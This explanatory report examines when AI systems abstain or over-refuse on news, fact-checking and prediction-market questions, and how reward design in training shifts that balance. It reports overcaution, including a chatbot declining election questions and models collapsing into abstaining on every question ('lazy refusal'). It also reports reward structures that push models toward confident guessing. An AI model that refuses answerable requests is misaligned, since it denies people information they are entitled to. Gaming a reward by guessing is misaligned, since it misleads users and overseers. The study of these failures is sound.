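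The two abstention rates, 8% and 0.3%, are not comparable. Bosse and colleagues started with 14,073 questions and filtered them, in part by keeping only those that another model rated as almost certainly resolvable. CruxBench kept every question, including the vague ones, so its resolver had more reasons to abstain.

### "Too early" and disputed markets

Polymarket settles its markets through a system called UMA. Somebody proposes an outcome and puts up money as a bond. If nobody objects within a set period, which can range from two hours to two days, the outcome stands. If somebody objects, the dispute can go to a vote among holders of UMA's digital tokens, and those who vote against the final result lose money. According to Kota, users dispute about 1.5% of proposals.

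UMA also has an AI resolver, OOTruthBot, which can return "Too Early" instead of a verdict. Kota says the bot does this when it has insufficient evidence. Taken literally, "Too Early" fits only the first row of the table above, where the event may still happen and waiting will settle the question. If the bot also returns it when the window has closed and the reports are missing, readers can't tell whether to wait or to search again. Kota gives the bot's accuracy as about 90% in one place and about 78% in another, but neither figure measures how often it returns "Too Early" or how often it should.

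Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested five models with web access on 259 disputed Polymarket markets for which UMA had reached a final decision. Each model judged each market three times, and the researchers compared the majority answer with UMA's.

| Model | Agreement with UMA | Same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
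| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

Surprisingly, the best of these did better on disputed markets than Kota's models did on ordinary ones. They could search the web freely instead of reading ten fixed sources, and a dispute over a large market attracts coverage of its own. Some of the agreement may also come from information published after UMA's decision. The researchers asked the models to ignore it, but as the first section explained, instructions and date filters don't reliably keep later information out.

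A model also cannot always discover UMA's decision from articles. A market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025 drew more than $200 million in trading. Zelensky then attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, a shirt and trousers. The dispute was over whether these clothes were a suit. UMA's voters decided that they were not, and many traders protested. More articles would not have helped, because the question was ambiguous.

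On such a market, a cautious resolver might reasonably abstain, but this would lower its agreement with UMA if UMA had ruled "yes" or "no". Wen and colleagues report agreement and stability, not how often a model judged the evidence or the rules inconclusive. Their results suggest that models can often predict how UMA will decide, but can't show whether a model would have been right to abstain.

### "Not enough information" in political fact-checking

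Fact-checking researchers have measured the third answer more directly. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had already judged. The models could choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or "Not enough information". In the main condition, each model also received three, six or nine summaries of PolitiFact articles, found by searching the site's whole archive. Every summary included PolitiFact's verdict, so a summary of the article about the claim itself would nearly always settle the matter.

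The researchers counted the evidence as sufficient if the retrieved summaries included the one for that claim, so they scored "not enough information" as correct when that summary was missing and wrong otherwise. By this measure, the models' accuracy was high, but the precision and recall of their abstentions were low.

This is because the search found the right summary for about 97% of the claims, so only about 30 out of 1,000 claims would lack it. A model that never abstained would be 97% accurate but would miss all 30. If it abstained on 100 claims, near the top of the typical range, at least 70 of those abstentions would be over-refusals, so its precision could not exceed 30%. NeoQA has the reverse imbalance, which makes precision look better instead.

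The low recall is the more worrying result, because it means models often rated a claim without the relevant summary, even though they were instructed to choose "Not enough information" if the summaries were irrelevant. Some of these ratings may still have been justified, since politicians repeat themselves and another summary in the set might have covered nearly the same claim. PolitiFact's verdict could also have been in a model's training data. The measure counts both cases as failures to abstain, so it probably overstates how often models were over-confident.

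The models did respond to failed searches to some extent. They chose "Not enough information" almost twice as often for "Pants on Fire" claims, for which the search also missed the right summary more often. But this only compares categories, and absurd claims may differ in other ways that make a model abstain.

### Chatbots on current events

A chatbot asked about the news isn't given a fixed set of articles. It may search the web or rely on memory, and the user often can't tell which. According to the newsletter Popular Information, about a quarter of American AI users say they get news from chatbots, though most do so only occasionally. Tests of these products are closer to real use than NeoQA is, but they make over-refusal much harder to detect. To call an abstention wrong, the tester has to know what evidence was available that day and whether the chatbot could have found it.

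A chatbot can also abstain for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In the two weeks before the British general election of July 2024, researchers asked three chatbots 100 questions about it. Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* (2024) found that ChatGPT-4o generally answered, while Google's Gemini often declined. Both got the same questions, so a shortage of evidence probably doesn't explain the difference. A rule against discussing elections would produce this pattern, and it would make a chatbot decline even when news articles clearly gave the answer. The study is good evidence that the products differed in how readily they answered, but it is more than two years old and doesn't show how a model judges whether it has enough evidence.

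NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, audits chatbots by asking them about false claims in circulation. It counts non-responses separately from answers that repeat the claim, which is essential for interpreting a change in the number of false answers. Suppose a chatbot repeats 20 of 100 false claims, refutes 50 and declines to comment on 30. If a new version repeats 35 and refutes 65, it gives more false answers and more correct ones because it has stopped abstaining. Someone who saw only the number of false answers would conclude that the new version knew less.

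NewsGuard picks claims that are already known to be false, so a non-response is often a real over-refusal, because evidence against the claim exists and a chatbot with web search could in principle find it. The exception is a very recent claim that nobody has publicly refuted yet. But an audit made up only of false claims cannot detect whether a chatbot is so cautious that it doubts true ones, since a chatbot that called every claim false would get a perfect score.

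The same limit applies to a test that NewsGuard ran with the American broadcaster NPR in the summer of 2026, using false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. These results are encouraging about over-confident answering, but the test set would also need true stories that sound just as unlikely to test for over-refusal.

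The British fact-checking charity Full Fact began a broader test in 2026. It asks leading chatbots the same questions every day, and its staff score the replies. The first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, came out in October and covers 22 questions over ten weeks, on subjects from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Two of the five scoring criteria relate to abstention. Transparency covers whether the chatbot communicates uncertainty and acknowledges its limits, and timeliness covers whether it recognises that its information may be out of date.

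Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. The recurring faults were mostly forms of over-confidence. Chatbots presented old figures or policies as current, and several gave a single answer where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Abstaining would not have been best in those cases either, because a chatbot can say which rule applies where or ask where the person lives. One model failed differently and stopped giving a coherent answer.

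Asking the same questions every day, rather than once, helps distinguish a chatbot's failures from gaps in the news. If a chatbot declines to answer on Sunday but answers correctly on Monday, and nothing relevant was published in between, the evidence was already available on Sunday and the refusal is a fairly clear case of over-refusal. A switch from a wrong answer to a right one under the same conditions would also suggest a problem with the chatbot rather than a change in the news. The published summary doesn't give a rate for such cases, and 22 questions are too few to estimate how often chatbots over-refuse on news in general. Full Fact plans further reports over the next year.

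Timing also matters for claims that nobody has checked yet. In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, Full Fact mentions an earlier trial in which chatbots made dozens of major errors about false claims. Full Fact's account of that trial separately lists the mistakes chatbots made before the charity had published its own article on the claim. Less evidence was available then, so "I can't confirm this yet" would more often have been the right reply. The same reply could be an over-refusal after publication, so a test that mixes the two periods can't distinguish justified caution from excessive caution.

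The largest of these studies came in 2025 from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Twenty-two public media organisations, in 18 countries and 14 languages, gave chatbots access to their content and asked about particular stories. About 45% of the responses contained errors, according to TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* (2025).

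This study is strong evidence that chatbots' answers about the news were often unreliable across many countries and several products. But we can learn little about abstention from the 45% figure, because it doesn't separate misread stories from guesses that filled a gap, and chatbots should have abstained only in the second case. It also doesn't show how often a chatbot declined a question that the broadcasters' own articles answered.

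## Training models and systems to abstain

Prompts, thresholds and readouts of hidden states leave the model unchanged. Developers can also train a model to abstain, but training easily changes how often it abstains without improving its judgement of when it should.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects questions with the desired replies, including "No Answer" where the text doesn't settle the question, and adjusts the model's parameters to make those replies more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes replies with higher rewards more likely. Most of the studies below use a version in which the model answers each question several times, and a reply counts as good if its reward is above the group's average. If every reply in a group is a definite answer, the model learns nothing directly about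 abstaining from that group.

### An experiment with dated questions

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, tried both methods on TimeQA, the collection of questions about a particular year or period. One question asks who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967. GPT-4o answered "Pierre Fabre". The right reply is "No Answer", because Karina had divorced in 1965 and, according to another TimeQA question, was married to Fabre from 1968 to 1974.

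The researchers mainly trained a small Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on worked solutions from OpenAI's o1, keeping only those that reached the right answer, because reinforcement learning failed without this step. The reward was then:

- 1 point for "No Answer" if the question has no answer
- up to 2 points for a definite answer if the question has one (up to 1 for sharing words with the right answer, and 1 more for matching it exactly)
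- 0 points for "No Answer" to an answerable question, or for a definite answer to an unanswerable one

This reward favours answering. Let *u* be the probability that the question is unanswerable, and suppose the model is sure that its candidate answer is right if there is an answer at all. Answering earns 2(1 − *u*) points on average and abstaining earns *u*, so answering is better when

2(1 − *u*) > *u*, that is, *u* < 2/3

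At *u* = 60%, for example, answering earns 0.8 points on average and abstaining earns 0.6, although the answer would be wrong six times out of ten. The advantage of answering is smaller if the candidate answer might be wrong even when an answer exists. If it has a 50% chance of being right in that case, the limit below which *u* favors answering falls to one half, ignoring partial credit for shared words.

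Reinforcement learning made the small model more accurate than GPT-4o. The small model matched the expected reply exactly on 43.4% of the easy questions and 35.8% of the hard ones, compared with 40.0% and 30.0% for GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning also increased correct abstentions on easy questions compared with fine-tuning alone, but on hard questions the model avoided abstaining and gave many more over-confident answers. Zhou and colleagues suggest that on hard questions a speculative answer is easier to produce than a justified abstention. The bias in the reward would also encourage speculative answers.

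Fine-tuning alone made the model over-confident. It over-refused less than before, but it also abstained less on unanswerable questions. However, this model is a weak baseline because it matched the expected reply exactly on only 1.8% of the easy questions.

### How many unanswerable questions to include

In the training set for easy questions, 12.4% have no answer. The model trained on this mix abstained on 123 of the 322 unanswerable test questions (38%) and on 228 of the 2,544 answerable ones (9%). Zhou and colleagues write that it "largely ignores abstention", which is stronger than their counts suggest. When they raised the share of unanswerable training questions to 50%, the model abstained on every test question.

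The reward helps explain this collapse. Let *g* be the average number of points a model earns for a definite answer to an answerable question, before it can tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. When 12.4% of questions are unanswerable, always answering earns 0.876*g* on average and always abstaining earns 0.124, so answering is better if *g* is above about 0.14. When 50% are unanswerable, answering is better only if *g* is above 1. Judging from its average test scores, the model trained on the original mix earned about 1.1 points per definite answer to an answerable question by the end of training. It probably earned less early in training, so abstaining on everything would have been the better strategy on the balanced set. Always abstaining is also much easier to learn than reasoning about dates.

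The researchers then tested their models on 3,000 SQuAD 2.0 questions, which require no reasoning about time. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Model | Abstained on 1,531 unanswerable questions | Abstained on 1,469 answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, no extra training | 82.7% | 71.3% |
| 1.5B, fine-tuned on TimeQA-Easy | 68.7% | 45.3% |
| 1.5B, reinforcement learning on TimeQA-Easy | 0.7% | 0.3% |
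| 7B, no extra training | 12.6% | 1.3% |
| 7B, fine-tuned on TimeQA-Easy | 69.4% | 22.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the small model abstained on only 11 of the 1,531 unanswerable questions. According to one passage, pharmacies in the Netherlands often use a symbol called the Bowl of Hygieia. When asked which country no longer uses the symbol, the model answered "Netherlands".

Zhou and colleagues conclude that abstention is hard to carry over to other kinds of question. Their figures support this for reinforcement learning but less clearly for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning made the small model abstain less and the larger one much more, but both got better at telling unanswerable questions from answerable ones. The gap between the abstention rates on unanswerable and answerable questions widened from 11 points to 23 for the small model and from 11 to 47 for the larger one. The larger model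 also refused far more answerable questions than before.

Every prompt told the model to write "No Answer" if there was no correct answer, and some added worked examples. A "negative" prompt, whose only example was an unanswerable question, increased both correct abstentions and over-refusals. Even a prompt whose only example had an answer made the model abstain more on easy questions. The examples seem mainly to have made the model more cautious, without making it better at judging the text.

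### Penalising wrong answers

Zhou's reward gives nothing for a wrong answer, so a model that guesses wrong loses only the point it might have earned by abstaining. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. If a model produces one abstention and one wrong answer to the same question, and both earn −1, training favors neither. Under *TruthRL*'s reward, the abstention scores above the average of the two and becomes more likely. When the group also contains right answers, the abstention usually scores below the group's average and becomes less likely.

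They tested this on CRAG, a collection of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the input. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B with several rewards for abstaining. For each reward, the threshold is the confidence above which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
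| −1 (same as a wrong answer) | 0% | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 (TruthRL) | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

TruthRL gave fewer wrong answers and more right ones than the original model. The increase in right answers came from training on the task, since the version that treated abstentions as errors gained even more. TruthRL's rate of right answers was 3.7 points lower than that version's, and its rate of wrong answers was 20.1 points lower.

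Wei and colleagues argue that the model abstains only when it lacks the knowledge. They did not label whether the documents settled each question, so they could not measure over-refusal directly, but their results on MuSiQue suggest some. On that dataset, TruthRL reduced wrong answers from 73.0% to 15.9% and got 15.0% right, while the version trained to treat abstentions as errors got 26.1% right. Some of the extra right answers were probably lucky guesses, but others were presumably to questions that TruthRL could have answered but abstained on.

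Fine-tuning can also make a model extremely cautious, depending on the training examples. In the same study, R-Tuning set "I don't know" as the correct answer to training questions that the model had failed in all of 256 attempts. The resulting model abstained on 91.3% of school mathematics problems, a subject outside the training data, and its accuracy on them fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. TruthRL raised accuracy on the same problems to 84.6% and reduced wrong answers from 16.3% to 12.7%.

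### How training collapses into constant abstention

The same reward for abstaining can affect models very differently. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied this reward on multiple-choice medical questions. At 0.3 points, IBM's Granite 2B abstained on every question. Qwen3 4B abstained on 41.0%, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. On open-ended questions the method hardly worked, because the models so rarely wrote "I don't know" that there was little for training to reinforce.

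Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search Wikipedia in several steps before answering. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one nothing. When abstaining earned as little as 0.05 points, a model that had not been shown example searches before this training abstained 99.9% of the time. Answering would have earned more on average whenever the model had more than a 5% chance of being right, and when trained without the abstention reward, it got 49.3% of the questions right. But early in training, a model that can barely search seldom finds the answer, while abstaining earns points immediately.

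Adding unanswerable questions also had unpredictable effects. When they made up 30% of the training set, the model that started from scratch abstained on 52.2% of the test questions, while a model that had first learned from 5,000 example searches abstained on 1.8%. The right share of unanswerable questions therefore depends on what the model can already do, which may also explain part of the collapse in the TimeQA experiment.

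Their own method, AWA-RL, makes the reward depend on the question. They first measure how often a model that never abstains gets the question right, *p*, and set the basic reward for abstaining to

1 − *p*^γ

where γ, the "courage" factor, is between 0 and 1. With *p* = 30%, abstaining earns 0.7 points if γ is 1 but only about 0.21 if γ is 0.2. During training, the reward also falls when the model abstains more than expected and rises when it abstains less. These are the results for the model that started with example searches, averaged over three sets of multi-hop questions:

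| Reward for abstaining | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| Fixed at 0.8 | 42.6% | 44.1% | 13.3% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 38.3% | 15.9% |

AWA-RL with γ = 0.2 gave about as many wrong answers as the fixed reward of 0.2, but its share of right answers was 4 points higher. This is a modest but real improvement in choosing when to abstain, though most of the difference between the rows still comes from how readily the model abstains.

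Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain mathematically why such a collapse is hard to reverse. If answering every question would lose points on average, and the model's tendency to answer is partly shared across questions, training makes answers rarer everywhere, including on questions the model can solve. The model then gets little feedback on its answers. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model, but its effect weakens at the same rate as the feedback. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress. Within ten training steps, the 1.5-billion-parameter model tested had stopped answering questions it could still solve.

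The proof relies on simplifying assumptions that an ordinary language model does not fully meet, but a related problem follows from simple arithmetic. Many developers divide the rewards in a group by their spread. If a group has one answer and seven abstentions, this turns a reward of 1 into +√7 and a penalty of −4.5 into −√7, so the size of the penalty no longer matters. The designer may have intended the model to answer only when it is more than 82% likely to be right, but from such groups it learns to answer above 50%.

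### Training the confidence instead

As a remedy, Che and colleagues propose making the model always give an answer with a confidence during training and rewarding it for accurate confidences. The threshold is applied only when people use the system, so training never rewards abstaining.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already trained a model in much this way. Their method, RLCR, gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence. With a confidence of 80%, a right answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one loses 0.64. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model states exactly that, its expected reward is

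*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*²

This increases with *p*, so the model also scores higher by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the point for correctness, it could earn a perfect score by giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence of zero.

The training data was built similarly to NeoQA. It contained 20,000 HotpotQA questions with eight paragraphs each. Both key paragraphs were present for a third of the questions, one was missing for another third, and both were missing for the rest. On ordinary HotpotQA questions, Qwen2.5 7B got 62.1% right after training with RLCR and 63.0% after training for correctness alone. Its calibration error was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 with correctness training. On six other datasets, the errors were 0.21 and 0.46, so calibration transferred only partly.

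Damani and colleagues gave the model no way to abstain, so their experiment doesn't measure rates of over-refusal or over-confident answering. Withholding answers below a confidence threshold would also remove many right ones, because a right answer had a higher confidence than a wrong one only 69% of the time. The reward depended on whether the answer was true, so if the model remembered the answer, high confidence earned full credit even when a key paragraph was missing. Using this method for NeoQA would require rewarding the model's confidence that the articles settle the question.

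Terven and colleagues tried to train one model to follow whatever threshold the prompt states. They trained Qwen3 14B on trivia questions at thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, using the threshold rule from the section on scoring as the reward, and tested it at 65% and 85%. The best version reduced wrong answers from 34 to about 6 per 100 questions, but right answers also fell, from 45 to 21.

The trained model had become more cautious but responded little to the threshold. Raising the threshold in the prompt from 65% to 85% lowered coverage by 2.0 percentage points. In a control whose reward always used a 75% threshold, the same change in the prompt lowered coverage by 2.2 points. The separate answer selector described in the first section did better, with about 26 right and 4 wrong answers per 100 questions. On a second set of questions, the selector and all the trained versions scored worse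 than a system that always abstains.

### What a system can do before abstaining

In NeoQA the articles are fixed, so a model that notices a gap can only abstain. A system with search tools should first look for the missing evidence. For example, if the April article about Selvia Renek is missing, the system can search for her name together with the hashtag, using only articles from before the question date. It should abstain only if the search finds nothing that connects her to it.

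Training can discourage this extra work, because abstaining takes less effort than another search. Zhang and colleagues call this "lazy refusal" and introduced the courage factor partly to counter it. The opposite error is to keep working after the evidence shows the task is impossible.

*HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests for both errors. It gives an agent the same request in two environments, one where the agent can complete the task and one where a change to the data, tools or permissions makes this impossible. The checks include looking for other ways the agent could still succeed in the second. Like NeoQA's paired instances, this design catches a system that always abstains as well as one that never does.

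They leave the model unchanged and improve its "harness", the program that manages its prompts, memory, tools and stopping rules. After each round, another model analyses the failures, and the system uses them to revise the harness and build harder pairs of tasks. The table shows four of the six methods they tested on 60 new pairs, all with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Harness | Abstained on impossible tasks | Completed possible tasks | Both right in a pair |
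|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.7% | 68.3% | 48.3% |
| Original with an instruction to abstain | 68.3% | 63.3% | 46.7% |
| Improved on tasks built from the original's failures | 78.3% | 75.0% | 73.3% |
| HERA | 83.3% | 76.7% | 70.0% |

The instruction reduced failures to abstain but also made the agent complete fewer of the possible tasks, much as the negative prompt did on TimeQA. HERA reduced failures to abstain and increased the number of possible tasks completed. A simpler method, which built tasks only from the original harness's failures, got two more pairs right than HERA, so the benefit of updating the tasks after every round is uncertain. Without further changes, the final harness also raised abstention on impossible tasks by an average of 15.3 percentage points across 19 other models. It roughly doubled the typical cost of use across 14 models.

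An early addition to the harness was a check that separates uncertainty the agent can still resolve from grounds for abstaining. Later additions made the agent compare sources and verify that all of a task's conditions hold at the same time. NeoQA's missing-link questions require something close to that last check. But the tasks in HERA use databases and software tools, and nobody has shown that the gains carry over to news.

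If searching again does not help, the system can report what is settled, such as Renek's doubt, and say what remains unconfirmed. None of the rewards in this section properly credits such a reply. Zhou's reward gives partial credit for words shared with the right answer, and TruthRL treats every reply as a right answer, a wrong answer or an abstention. Training on these rewards therefore does not encourage partial answers.

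The system can also pass the question to a person, as Kota proposes for prediction markets on which the models disagree. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) lets a model stop partway through its reasoning and switch to a fallback, such as a refusal or a referral, for a fixed reward. This reward works like the credit for abstaining in the threshold rule, so if a referral is worth 0.6 points, the model should refer every question on which it is less than 60% sure. A referral is worth more when an editor is available immediately than when the editor will reply tomorrow.

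### Choosing the operating point

The acceptable amount of over-refusal depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be. *Honesty over Accuracy* suggests penalizing a wrong answer by 1 point in homework help and 100 points in medical diagnosis, which correspond to confidence thresholds of 50% and about 99%.

In the TruthRL results, the best of the four trained versions depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *L* points. The version that hardly ever abstains is best if *L* is below about 0.2, the standard version is best between about 0.2 and 1.7, and the most cautious version is best above that. If *L* exceeds about 3.2, even the most cautious version loses more points from wrong answers than it gains from right ones, so it would be better to use none of them.

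The best choice also depends on what share of questions the evidence leaves open. In the SQuAD 2.0 test, fine-tuning on TimeQA reduced the share of unanswerable questions to which the 7-billion-parameter model gave definite answers from 87% to 31%, but raised over-refusal from 1% to 22%. Ignoring misreadings, if half of a system's questions are unanswerable, this fine-tuning is worthwhile unless an over-refusal is more than about 2.7 times as bad as an over-confident answer. If only a tenth are unanswerable, it is worthwhile only when an over-confident answer is more than about 3.4 times as bad as an over-refusal.
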